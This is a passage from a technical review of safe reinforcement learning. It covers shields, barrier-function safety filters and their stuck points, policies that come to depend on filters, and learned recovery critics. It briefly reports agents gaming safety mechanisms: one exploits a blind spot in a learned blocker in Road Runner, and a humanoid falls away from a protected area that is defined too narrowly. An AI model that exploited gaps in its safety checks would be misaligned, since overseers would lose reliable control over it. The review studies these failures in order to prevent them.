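| None | 92.7 | 55.3 | 90.9 | 11.7 |
| One-step | 79.2 | 0.4 | 85.9 | 0.6 |
| Two-step | 82.0 | 0.6 | 86.2 | 0.9 |
| Long-horizon | 79.9 | 0.2 | 85.2 | 0.4 |

Each of the three shields removed nearly all the violations, and looking further ahead made almost no difference. Reed and colleagues think their model overstated the risks, which would make even the one-step shield cautious. The results are much better than the formal guarantees, since a 5 per cent risk at each step would allow a 99 per cent chance of at least one violation in 90 steps. Policies trained with a shield did worse at the task, completing 62 to 75 per cent of missions, because they came to rely on its corrections.

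### Why a limit on risk can leak

The third satellite shield is a common type that permits an action if the agent could still keep the total risk below a limit by behaving as safely as possible afterwards. The review describes a flaw in this approach. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent over four steps, and the agent can choose a harmless action or one with an 8 per cent risk of harm. At each step, the risky action followed by harmless ones stays within the limit, so the shield allows it. An agent that takes the risky action all four times has a 28 per cent chance of causing harm. As with the "selfish" estimates of separately trained policies, each calculation assumes that the agent will behave safely later, but the task policy doesn't do so.

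A shield could add up the risks already taken, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each offering a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the risk of death is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the rooms is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in death. When the agent proposes the fatal action after heads, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done after tails. If the shield allows the fatal action in both rooms, it allows the policy that always ends in death, and if it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a safe policy.

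The leak can be large in practice. In a power-management task, where an agent serves requests before its battery runs out, an agent trained only for reward had a 47.9 per cent risk of failure. An agent that acted at random had a 13.1 per cent risk, so training for the task had made the agent more dangerous. A common step-by-step shield blocked none of the trained agent's actions, whether the limit was 1, 5 or 20 per cent.

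Heck and colleagues' own shields stayed within all three limits. Their method first allows only the safest actions, then adds risky ones from recorded behaviour, checking after each addition that even the worst policy the shield allows is within the limit. At the 5 per cent limit, such a shield allowed 85 per cent of the agent's choices in the power-management task. The order of the records matters because actions allowed early can use up the risk that more useful actions would need later.

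### Replacing the model with a learned critic

All these shields need a model, and for many robots nobody has one that is good enough. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) uses a learned safety critic instead, so its method is not a shield in the strict sense. The method gives the agent a budget for expected future harm. At each step, the task policy proposes probabilities for its actions and assigns part of the budget to each. If the expected total is too high, the method shifts just enough probability to the action that the critic rates safest.

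If the critic's estimates are never wrong by more than $\Delta$, and the starting budget $d$ is large enough to be achievable, the expected cost is at most

$$d + \frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor for costs. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.05 adds up to 10 to the permitted cost. That equals the whole budget in four of the paper's six test tasks. The method still did well in those four. In two simulated running tasks, costs stayed within the budget throughout training, and in two tasks where a robot drives in circles, they did so after the first few steps. In the other two, where a robot has to reach a goal around hazards, costs sometimes exceeded the limit, though less than with most of the competing methods.

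The budget limits only the average cost. In the paper's example, the best policy under a budget of 0.5 takes a costly action half the time, which an ordinary shield would never allow. Unlike the tank's shield, the bound also depends on the task policy, because its usefulness depends on how accurate the critic is on the actions the agent takes. Like the corridor robot, a policy trained for reward will favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

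## Control filters: robots that get stuck and policies that depend on the filter

Shields computed from logical rules choose among a short list of actions. For continuous commands such as speed, steering or thrust, engineers usually use a safety filter instead. One common design hands control to a backup, and another adjusts the command.

### The simplex filter and the barrier filter

A simplex filter has a backup controller that is worse at the task but keeps the system safe. The filter executes the task policy's command unless that command would take the system out of the safe set, in which case the backup takes over. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) uses a simplex filter to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. For each proposed torque, the filter simulates the next state and then up to 100 steps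 with the backup in control. If the pendulum would stay within the limit, the filter applies the torque.

This version is "implicit" because the filter uses simulation to check whether a state is safe. An "explicit" version uses a formula. For example, when a spacecraft approaches another to dock, Hamilton and colleagues limit its speed to 0.2 metres per second plus about 0.002 metres per second for every metre between them. At 100 metres, the limit is about 0.4 metres per second.

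A barrier filter finds the permitted command closest to the one the task policy proposed. The designer writes a function $h(x)$, called a control barrier function, that is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. For a robot whose command $u$ is simply its velocity, the filter solves

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{task}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot u + a\,h(x) \ge 0.$$

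The term $\nabla h(x) \cdot u$ is the rate at which $h$ changes as the robot moves. The safety margin $h$ can therefore shrink, but no faster than $a$ times its current value. At the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$, $h$ cannot shrink at all, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

### A robot that stops in front of an obstacle

Suppose a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre sits at the origin and the goal is at $(2, 0)$. The task controller commands a velocity equal to the remaining displacement, so from 4 metres away it asks for 4 metres per second. The barrier function is $h = x^2 + y^2 - 1$, with $a = 1$. The robot approaches from the left along the horizontal axis:

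| Position | Task command | Margin $h$ | Highest permitted forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(-2, 0)$ | $(4, 0)$ | 3 | 0.75 |
| $(-1.5, 0)$ | $(3.5, 0)$ | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| $(-1.1, 0)$ | $(3.1, 0)$ | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | $(3, 0)$ | 0 | 0 |

At $(-1, 0)$ the gradient of $h$ is $(-2, 0)$, so the constraint becomes $-2u_x \ge 0$. This forbids any forward movement but allows any sideways movement, so the robot could go round. But the permitted command closest to the controller's command of $(3, 0)$ is $(0, 0)$, because adding a sideways component would increase the distance between them. The robot stops and stays there. Both parts work as intended, since the controller would reach the goal from anywhere if there were no obstacle, and the filter has prevented a collision.

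*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition for such stuck points. Under this condition, the velocity-controlled robot is stuck at a point on the edge of the safe set if the task command points straight into the obstacle, so that $u_{\text{task}} = \delta\,\nabla h$ with $\delta < 0$. At the stuck point in this example, $(3, 0) = -1.5 \times (-2, 0)$, so $\delta = -1.5$. On the far side of the obstacle, at $(1, 0)$, the command points away from the obstacle and the robot can move. The constant $a$ does not appear in the condition, so tuning $a$ can't remove a stuck point.

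### When a stuck point attracts the robot

A robot that reaches the obstacle slightly off the axis slides around it. At an angle $\varphi$ round the edge from the stuck point, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the obstacle, leaving a speed of $2\sin\varphi$ along the edge, away from the stuck point. A robot that starts 1 degree from the stuck point gets a quarter of the way round in about 2.4 seconds. The stuck point is therefore a saddle. Only robots that start exactly on the axis get stuck there, and a small disturbance frees them.

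Now suppose the designer makes the controller correct sideways errors four times as strongly, so its command is $(2 - x,\ -4y)$. With no obstacle, the robot still reaches the goal and returns to the axis faster. But at the obstacle, the speed along the edge becomes $\sin\varphi\,(2 - 3\cos\varphi)$, which is negative for angles up to 48 degrees. A robot that touches the obstacle within 48 degrees of the stuck point, on either side, slides to that point, and a small nudge no longer frees it. There are also two new saddles, one on each side at 48 degrees.

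*Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) shows that a linear system in the plane can have up to three stuck points at a round or elliptical obstacle if the controller can push in every direction. In the same setting, the designer can always find a task controller that leaves only one, a saddle. The stuck points therefore depend on the task controller, even when the filter and the obstacle stay the same.

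For an obstacle of any shape in the plane, Mestres and colleagues prove that the number of stuck points is odd, with one more saddle than attracting points, provided that every stuck point is one of these two types. At least one stuck point therefore always exists. No continuous controller can both avoid the obstacle and reach the goal from every starting point, so the best possible outcome is a single saddle. If the safe set is an enclosed region, like a room, the number of stuck points is even, with equally many of each type, and there may be none.

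Mestres and colleagues describe a worse obstacle, with a non-convex shape that creates an attracting stuck point whichever stabilising task controller the designer chooses. In another example, the system can get stuck anywhere along a stretch of the edge.

### Drifting away, going in circles and chattering

A filtered system can also move forever without reaching its goal. Suppose $x$ changes at the rate $x + y$, and the controller can change only $y$. To stop $x$ from growing, the controller must bring $y$ down to $-x$ or lower. If the safety rule is $y \ge -1$, then once $x$ exceeds 1, $x + y$ is positive for every permitted $y$, so $x$ grows without limit even though the system never breaks the rule.

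Mestres and colleagues prove that every linear system with fewer controls than state variables has some safety rule that produces this effect under any controller that obeys the rule. But if the unsafe region is bounded, a large enough $a$ keeps the system from drifting away. In the plane, a large enough $a$ also rules out endless loops.

In one three-dimensional example, the goal lies 2 units from the centre of a ball-shaped obstacle with a radius of 1. The system spirals in to the goal without the filter, but with the filter, a system on the far side of the ball can circle on its surface forever. This loop exists for every value of $a$.

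A more common problem is chattering, in which the task policy keeps driving the robot toward a limit and the filter keeps stopping it, so the robot moves back and forth. With a simplex filter, for example, the backup may pull the robot away from the limit, after which the task policy regains control and drives it forward again.

All the results on stuck points assume a fixed task controller. A policy trained with the filter active could in principle learn to go around the obstacle, because pushing against the filter would earn no reward. But the policy might then come to depend on the filter.

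### Agents that learned to depend on the filter

Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. The tasks were balancing the pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They trained the agents with either PPO, which learns only from actions chosen by its current policy, or SAC, which can also learn from other data. Some agents trained without a filter and others with a simplex or barrier filter, and some agents in each group were penalised for unsafe behaviour. After training, every agent attempted its task 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

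The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the PPO agents docked, first with the filter on and then with it off:

| Filter used in training | 2D, no penalty | 2D, penalty | 3D, no penalty | 3D, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit simplex | 85 → 83 | 88 → 89 | 60 → 55 | 94 → 93 |
| Implicit simplex | 92 → 34 | 73 → 46 | 50 → 44 | 89 → 92 |
| Explicit barrier | 96 → 23 | 93 → 80 | 68 → 54 | 89 → 89 |
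| Implicit barrier | 96 → 19 | 95 → 77 | 3 → 0 | 3 → 0 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent and give no overall rate. In their table, success was more than 10 percentage points lower with the filter off in 7 of the 14 groups that could dock with it on. The largest falls were in two-dimensional docking, among agents that received no penalty. Within a group, whether an agent became dependent also varied with the random seed.

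Docking success understates how much the agents depend on the filter for safety. In two dimensions, the agents trained with the explicit simplex filter and no penalty docked almost as often when the filter was removed, but they broke the speed limit in about 155 of the 230 steps of an average attempt. Those trained with the penalty broke it about once in 700 steps.

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the explicit simplex filter for training because it intervenes only at the last moment, which lets the agent explore more. The penalties may also have helped. The penalty was at least 0.1 points per step for breaking the speed limit but only 0.001 for an intervention, and the scores suggest that this filter allowed some speeding. If so, its agents received the larger penalty and had a stronger reason to slow down by themselves.

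Chance also affects comparisons between the filters. Four groups of PPO agents trained in two dimensions with penalties but no filter, so the choice of filter shouldn't have affected their results with the filter off. Their success rates in that condition still ranged from 68 to 93 per cent. Comparing filter on with filter off is more reliable because it uses the same agents.

In three dimensions, PPO agents that had trained with penalties but no filter docked in 80 per cent of attempts when they ran without a filter. With the implicit barrier filter, they docked in only 3 per cent. The filter changed their commands at every step.

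Hamilton and colleagues report that dependence on the filter was more common with PPO than with SAC, but the evidence for this is weak. The SAC agents hardly ever docked, with or without a filter, so their success rate could not fall much. Their scores, however, often dropped sharply when the filter was off.

On the pendulum, most agents learned to balance without the filter's help. The exception was a group of PPO agents whose training data recorded the filter's corrected commands instead of their own. They stayed within the limit for all 200 steps with the filter but for only 65 on average without it. In docking, PPO agents trained this way almost never succeeded. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, state that algorithms like PPO must learn from the command the agent proposed, even when the filter executes a different one.

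The best set-up overall used penalties for violations and no filter during training. When training itself has to be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and adding a penalty each time it intervenes.

### A proof that filtering need not cost performance

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not reduce the performance an agent can eventually reach. Like the shield in the corridor, the filter $\phi$ leaves permitted actions unchanged and replaces the rest. It is perfect if the permitted set $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains exactly the actions that are certain to keep the system inside the largest safe set.

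The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. In this filtered decision process, the agent may propose any action $a$, but the next state and the reward are those of the executed action:

$$P_\phi(s' \mid s, a) = P(s' \mid s, \phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s, \phi(s,a)).$$

The theorem makes three claims:

- The system never leaves the safe set during training, whatever the agent proposes.
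- A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered one.
- If a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in the filtered process, then running it through the same filter gives a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that is always safe.

The first claim follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered process is an ordinary decision problem with fixed rules and bounded rewards, so existing convergence proofs apply to it.

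For the third, Oh and colleagues compare the equations that define the best achievable value $V$ in each problem. In the filtered process the agent maximises over all actions, and in the original problem it maximises over the safe ones, but the two maxima are equal:

$$\max_{a \in A} \bigl\{ r(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, \phi(s,a)] \bigr\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)} \bigl\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s, a] \bigr\}.$$

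This is because $\phi$ can produce every safe action and no others. Each equation has exactly one solution, so the best achievable value is the same in both problems. A policy's return in the filtered process also equals the return of its filtered actions in the real one, which completes the proof.

Suppose that in the corridor, passing slowly and stopping are both completely safe, passing slowly earns 7 points and stopping earns 0, and the filter replaces "continue" with "stop". Proposing "continue" then earns 0 points, so the agent's best choice is to pass slowly for 7, as it would be if "continue" didn't exist.

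### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies only if the filter is free of errors and blocks no safe actions. Training must also start inside the safe set, the environment and the filter must stay the same, and the learning algorithm must find a nearly optimal policy. The theorem doesn't cover how long finding such a policy takes.

The barrier filter in the worked example does not meet this standard. At $(-2, 0)$ it cuts the robot's speed from 4 metres per second to 0.75, although the obstacle is still a metre away and a robot that can change its velocity instantly does not need to slow down yet. A policy trained through this filter could learn to go round the obstacle, but it might take longer than necessary.

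The theorem also applies only if the same filter stays on after training. Hamilton and colleagues switched the filter off, so their results are compatible with the theorem. As with a correcting shield, an unsafe proposal can earn the same reward as a safe one. If the corridor filter replaces "continue" with "pass slowly", both proposals earn 7 points, so a policy that always proposes "continue" is optimal with the filter but dangerous without it. A penalty for interventions makes the unsafe proposal earn less, which gives the agent a reason to propose the safe action itself.

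Oh and colleagues tested their approach on two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated environments. In one, a small car had to reach a goal among pillars, and in the other it had to drive round a circle inside a square wall as fast as possible. They compared two learned filters with ordinary SAC and with CPO, an algorithm that limits the average number of violations. They ran each method with five random seeds.

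One filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car could stop safely. It had no violations on either task. The other relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and had some violations, though fewer than SAC or CPO. Both filters matched SAC's final return on the goal task. On the circle task, the simulating filter gave a higher return than any other method.

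These results support the theorem but do not test it directly, because neither filter is perfect. Beating unfiltered SAC also goes beyond the theorem, which guarantees only matching the best safe policy. Oh and colleagues suggest the filter helped by concentrating training on productive, safe driving. The network-based filter had a further advantage because they tried several safety thresholds and kept the best-performing one.

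### Training drones and humanoids through the filter

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured how training through a filter affects a small drone's performance. In simulation, the drone had to follow a figure-eight that extended slightly beyond its permitted area. Their filter plans a few commands ahead and changes the proposed command as little as possible while keeping a safe plan available. In training, they subtracted a penalty from the reward proportional to the squared size of each correction and started every flight from a state the filter could keep safe.

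The maximum return was 250. The last column measures how abruptly the commands changed when the filter was on, which is a sign of chattering:

| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Abruptness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 16.4 |
| No filter, violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 4.7 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 7.5 |
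| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 3.0 |

Training through the filter raised the return by up to 7 per cent over training with neither a filter nor a penalty, and it made the flight much smoother. A simple penalty for violations, with no filter in training, gave much of the same improvement, raising the return to 210.3 and cutting the abruptness to 4.7. The filter's clearest advantage was safety during training, when the drone broke its limits in about 0.2 per cent of steps with the filter, compared with 67 to 83 per cent without it.

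The third column shows the same dependence on the filter that Hamilton and colleagues found, and how it varies with the size of the penalty, a question they had left open. With a small correction weight, the policy was nearly useless without the filter. With a weight of 10 or more, it earned the same return with the filter on or off. It still broke the limits when the filter was off, so the filter was still needed even with a large penalty.

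On a real drone, training through the filter raised the return from 263.5 to 316.1, out of a maximum of 375, and lowered the abruptness from 237 to 200. But a policy trained without the filter and with a violation penalty of 1 had a return of 311.7 and an abruptness of only 144, so for that task the penalty alone provided nearly all the gain in return.

*FAITH* tests the effect of training through the filter by removing only that step. On the Safety Gymnasium circle task, the return fell from 19.20 to 8.96, and the share of safe runs fell from 100 to about 98 per cent. Safety probably fell because a policy that had never adapted to the filter proposed more unsafe actions, which also made it harder to train a good filter. Training a new task policy behind the finished filter gave a return of 18.46, so the filter can be reused.

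The filter in *FAITH* is a neural network that produces the corrected command directly. During training, it minimises the size of its correction plus a heavy penalty for predicted harm. If no safe action exists, a barrier filter's optimisation problem has no solution, but the *FAITH* objective can still be minimised, which moves the filter towards the least harmful action.

On a simulated humanoid robot walking near areas it had to avoid, this filter raised the share of safe runs from 80.37 to 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return. When the simulation also gave the robot a push, the filter raised safety from 22 to 85 per cent, but the return dropped from 123 to 80. The robot had learned to give up its balance and fall away from the protected area. A fall counted as safe because the designers had defined harm only as entering that area.

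## Learned recovery policies on physical robots

A simplex filter hands control to a backup when the task policy's command would take the robot out of the safe set. The filter needs a formula or a simulator to check this, and a robot that works from camera images usually has neither. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) keeps the two controllers but has the robot learn both the recovery policy and the test for when to use it. In the paper's example, a robot is learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If the robot tips the carton over, somebody has to clean up before it can continue learning.

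### Learning from deliberate collisions

The robot first learns about danger from recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the team placed the robot at random and steered it into the nearest obstacle. The recordings don't need to include any task successes, and a person can supervise the collisions.

From these recordings, the robot learns a safety critic:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\bigr].$$

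Here $c_t$ is 1 if the current state is a violation and 0 otherwise. A violation ends the attempt, so a violating state has a risk of 1. In any other state, the risk is the average risk at the next step multiplied by a discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$.

The task policy then proposes an action. The robot executes the action if its estimated risk is at most a threshold $\varepsilon_{\text{risk}}$. Otherwise the recovery policy, which learns to minimise the estimated risk, chooses the action. The critic and both policies keep learning while the robot practises.

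The threshold applies to a discounted risk rather than the probability of harm, so even a certain collision can fall below it if it is several steps away. On the physical robot, the team used $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.55$ and a threshold of 0.05. A certain collision five steps away then has a risk of $0.55^5 \approx 0.050$, just over the threshold, and one six steps away has a risk of only 0.028. If the robot needs six steps to avoid an obstacle, even an exact critic triggers recovery too late. A higher discount factor gives earlier warning, but the team found that too high a value spreads the risk over so many states that the critic can barely distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

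When the recovery policy takes over, Thananjeyan and colleagues record the outcome under the action the task policy proposed, not the one the robot took. If the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away, the task policy learns that proposing to drive into the wall moves the robot backwards. In their test, the robot rarely completed its task without this relabelling.

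### Simulated tasks and a surgical robot

The team tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks. Four were navigation tasks, one of which used images as input. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling the blocks around it, and in one of these it also had to avoid a moving arm. The team compared Recovery RL with five methods that train a single policy for both reward and safety, running each method ten times.

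The main score was the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. This ratio exaggerates differences when violations are rare, since 99 successes score 100 with no violations but 50 with one. But Recovery RL was also among the safest methods on every task, and its success rate matched or beat the next best method's on all but the task with the moving arm.

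The recordings mattered more than later practice. In the simpler block task, performance fell sharply when the critic and recovery policy had no recordings to start from, but fell much less when they stopped learning once practice began. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000.

The physical robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cable-driven arms are expensive, delicate and rather imprecise. Using images from an overhead camera, it had to bring its instrument tip within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles. The team recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of them with violations, to train the critic. Over three runs, Recovery RL's ratio of task successes to constraint violations was about three times that of the next best method.

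This evidence is encouraging but fairly thin. On the robot, the team compared the method with only two alternatives, one that ignored safety and one that used an adjustable penalty. A neural network detected the collisions, so the count excludes any it missed.

### Which part failed

Thananjeyan and colleagues also recorded which policy was in control during each violation, and the table gives the percentage that occurred under the recovery policy. The direct version of the recovery policy outputs an action immediately, while the planning version uses a learned model of the robot's movements to predict several steps ahead.

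| Task | Direct recovery | Planning recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 95 | 98 |
| Maze | 83 | 86 |
| Maze from images | 72 | 58 |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55 | 27 |
| Physical robot | 0 | Not tested |

In the first block task, the critic nearly always detected the danger, but the recovery policy could not prevent the accident, perhaps in some cases because the warning came too late. On the physical robot, the critic missed every collision, so a better recovery policy would not have prevented any of them. The team suggests that where recovery is hard to learn, the system could call a human supervisor when the critic gives a warning. This could help in the block task, but not on the physical robot, where the critic gave no warning.

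### A critic without enough data

Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *MESA* that a robot needs many examples of unsafe behaviour to learn what is safe, and that producing them is itself unsafe. Worn joints or a weak battery can also make old recordings misleading. They therefore train the critic on recordings from many versions of an environment, so that it adapts to a new version from a small recording. In simulation, this cut violations by up to half.

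The task policy can make gaps in the data more dangerous, because it goes wherever it expects reward, as an agent did when it found a blind spot in a learned classifier in the game Road Runner. One defence is to hand over when the critic is uncertain as well as when the estimated risk is high. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, use a critic that outputs four numbers, $m$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It converts $m$ into a risk between 0 and 1 and calculates its uncertainty as

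$$\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)},$$

where $\nu$ measures how much evidence supports the estimate. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the uncertainty is 1 when $\nu = 1$ and 0.25 when $\nu = 4$. The threshold in their physical experiment was 0.45, so the robot would hand over in the first case even if the estimated risk were low. During training, the critic pays a penalty for claiming strong evidence when its estimate is wrong.

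The recovery policy learned before the task from 200 demonstrations in which people steered the robot away from near-failures. It did not keep learning during the task, because experimenting close to a failure could damage the robot.

In the physical experiment, a Franka arm learned to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas above a motherboard. Each method had three training sessions of three hours. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per session and the success rate of the final policy:

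| Method | Unsafe events | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 56 | 71% |
| Penalty for violations | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery, older critic, risk only | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery, new critic, risk only | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery, new critic, risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

The last two methods use the same critic and recovery policy, so the fall from 32 to 15 comes from the uncertainty test. This is good evidence for the idea, though the arm still had an unsafe event about every 12 minutes.

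The uncertainty estimate is also learned, and it can fail in unfamiliar conditions, where the robot needs it most. In a separate test of the critic, Shithil and Liu added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. The share of unsafe attempts the critic detected fell from 82 to 57 per cent. A group of critics, with uncertainty measured by how much they disagreed, did worse, detecting 43 per cent. Shithil and Liu state that their method does not guarantee zero violations.

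### A task policy that keeps proposing unsafe actions

Early in training, the critic may wrongly allow an unsafe action that earns a high reward. *RECREG* argues that the task policy can then get stuck proposing this action even after the critic improves, and that the relabelling in Recovery RL does not solve the problem.

The corridor robot illustrates the difference. Suppose its task policy has learned that "continue" is worth 10 points, but the improved critic now blocks it and the robot passes slowly instead, earning 7. The three methods learn different things from this:

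| Method | New evidence about "continue" | New evidence about "pass slowly" |
|---|---|---|
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | Worth 7 | None |
| Shithil and Liu | None | Worth 7 |
| *RECREG* | Worth 0 | Worth 7 |

With relabelling, the two actions get the same value, as they did behind the corridor filter. Under Shithil and Liu's rule, nothing directly corrects the old value of 10. They acknowledge that the robot may switch back and forth early in training, but in the training run they plot, takeovers became less frequent as the policy improved.

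The safety-aware update in *RECREG* sets the value of every blocked action to zero:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}\bigl[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\bigr] & \text{if the shield permits } a, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The agent makes this correction without executing the blocked action, and it also learns from the backup action it does execute. *RECREG* proves that, in environments with finitely many states, the values converge to those of the best policy that uses only permitted actions.

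The proof requires rewards that are never negative, so that zero is the lowest possible value. In the block-lifting tasks, the robot loses a point at every step until it lifts the block. Permitted actions would then have negative values, so a blocked action worth zero would look like the best choice. A designer would need to give blocked actions a value lower than any value the task can produce.

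The results depend heavily on how the agent estimates risk. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost and one piece of food, the target was to avoid the ghost in 99 per cent of episodes:

| Method | Average return (maximum 1) | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 0.989 | 39.6% |
| *RECREG*, exact probabilities supplied | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| *RECREG*, probabilities estimated from experience | 0.063 | 98.4% |
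| *RECREG*, learned safety critic | 0.912 | 89.4% |

With exact probabilities, the agent was safe and nearly always got the food. With estimated probabilities, it was almost safe enough but rarely got the food, and with a learned critic it missed the safety target by a wide margin. Both learned versions did better in most of the simpler environments. The experiments don't show how much the safety-aware update contributes, because none of them removes only that part.

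### How small risks add up

The critic in Recovery RL estimates the risk of the combined policy, including risks that the task policy will take later. *RECREG* instead estimates the risk of taking one action and then following the backup. This permits more actions, but a fixed limit on this risk would leak in the same way as the satellite's long-horizon shield. If the limit is 5 per cent and the backup is completely safe, the task policy can take a 5 per cent risk at each of ten steps, and the probability of at least one harm is

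$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

*RECREG* prevents this by giving each step its own allowance $\varepsilon_t$ and requiring the allowances to add up to no more than the total $\varepsilon$. For a total of 5 per cent over ten steps, each step could have 0.5 per cent, and the overall risk would be $1 - 0.995^{10}$, or about 4.9 per cent.

If the task has no fixed end, the allowances have to shrink. One formula that works is

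$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}, \qquad t = 0, 1, 2, \dots$$

With a total of 5 per cent, it gives:

| Step | Allowance | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 3.04% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 3.80% |
| 10 | 0.030% | 4.71% |
| 100 | 0.0003% | 4.97% |

The proof considers the last task action before a harm. When the shield approved that action, the risk of harm from then on under the backup was below $\varepsilon_t$. Over all the steps, these risks add up to at most $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes nothing about the task policy, so the guarantee also holds for a more capable one, as long as the risk estimates are correct.

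The proof omits harm that happens before the shield has approved any task action. Suppose the total risk allowance is 5 per cent, split evenly over two steps, and every action at the first step carries a 4.9 per cent risk. The shield blocks the task policy, but the backup's action carries the same risk. At the second step, the shield approves a task action with a 2.4 per cent risk, even though the backup could have avoided all risk. The overall risk is about 7.2 per cent, although the starting state and the allowances meet the theorem's conditions. The guarantee holds if the backup is completely safe from the starting state, or if the designer counts the backup's initial risk as part of the total.

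Small risk allowances can also mean that the task policy rarely acts. A total allowance of 5 per cent, divided evenly over 400 steps, permits 0.0125 per cent per step. If even the safest action is riskier than that, the backup stays in control. *RECREG* describes dividing the total evenly as typically too cautious and suggests subtracting only each action's immediate risk from the remaining total.

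The version of *RECREG* for images allows a fixed 1 per cent chance of harm at each step, which gives up the guarantee. That limit would permit harm in almost every episode of 1,000 steps. The agent did far better than that in a simulated driving task, where the violation rate fell from 0.084 without a shield to 0.004 with one, but the average return also fell, from 17.4 to 7.6.

### Checking that recovery will work

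A robot can check whether recovery is likely to succeed before it takes a risky action, rather than rely on a recovery policy that may fail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a simple backup controller and a region in which that controller can keep the system indefinitely. Before each task action, a shield predicts what would happen if the backup controller took over immediately afterwards. It permits the action only if the system would, with high enough probability, stay safe and reach that region within a fixed number of steps.

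The predictions come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of likely outcomes instead of a single one. The range is wide where the model has little data, so in unfamiliar states some of the predicted paths are more likely to cross a safety limit, and the backup takes over. The uncertainty test in SEVI has a similar effect, but here the uncertainty is part of calculating whether the rescue will succeed.

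Goodall and Belardinelli prove that if the step allowances add up to $\varepsilon$, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most $\varepsilon$, whatever the task policy proposes. The system must start inside the backup's region, and this requirement also rules out the problem with the proof in *RECREG*. The learned model's uncertainty estimates must be accurate, so the guarantee doesn't cover training before the model has enough data. Goodall and Belardinelli report no safety violations in experiments on a suite of control environments, including one where a cart balances a pole.

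The method is meant for systems whose dynamics are unknown, but the designer has to supply a backup controller and a region where that controller is certain to work. This is feasible for a pole on a cart, where engineers know the balanced position and can calculate a region around it. It would be much harder for the da Vinci and Franka arms, which worked from camera images and had to learn to recognize dangerous states.

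## A learned blocker that failed in the game Road Runner

A safety module can also learn from a person who watches the agent and stops it before it does harm. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. They wanted an agent to learn each game without causing a single catastrophe, even at the start, and without a person having to watch all of its training.

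### A person blocks, then a classifier takes over

The scheme has three steps:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watches a slowed-down game and checks every action the agent proposes. If an action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward.
2. A neural network called the blocker learns from these decisions to predict which actions the person would block.
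3. The person leaves, and the blocker guards the agent alone for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

The blocker scores each action and blocks those above a threshold. The team set the threshold to catch every known catastrophe, accepting some false alarms. The blocker works like a correcting shield, but it learns from examples and has no model of the game, so there is no proof that it is safe.

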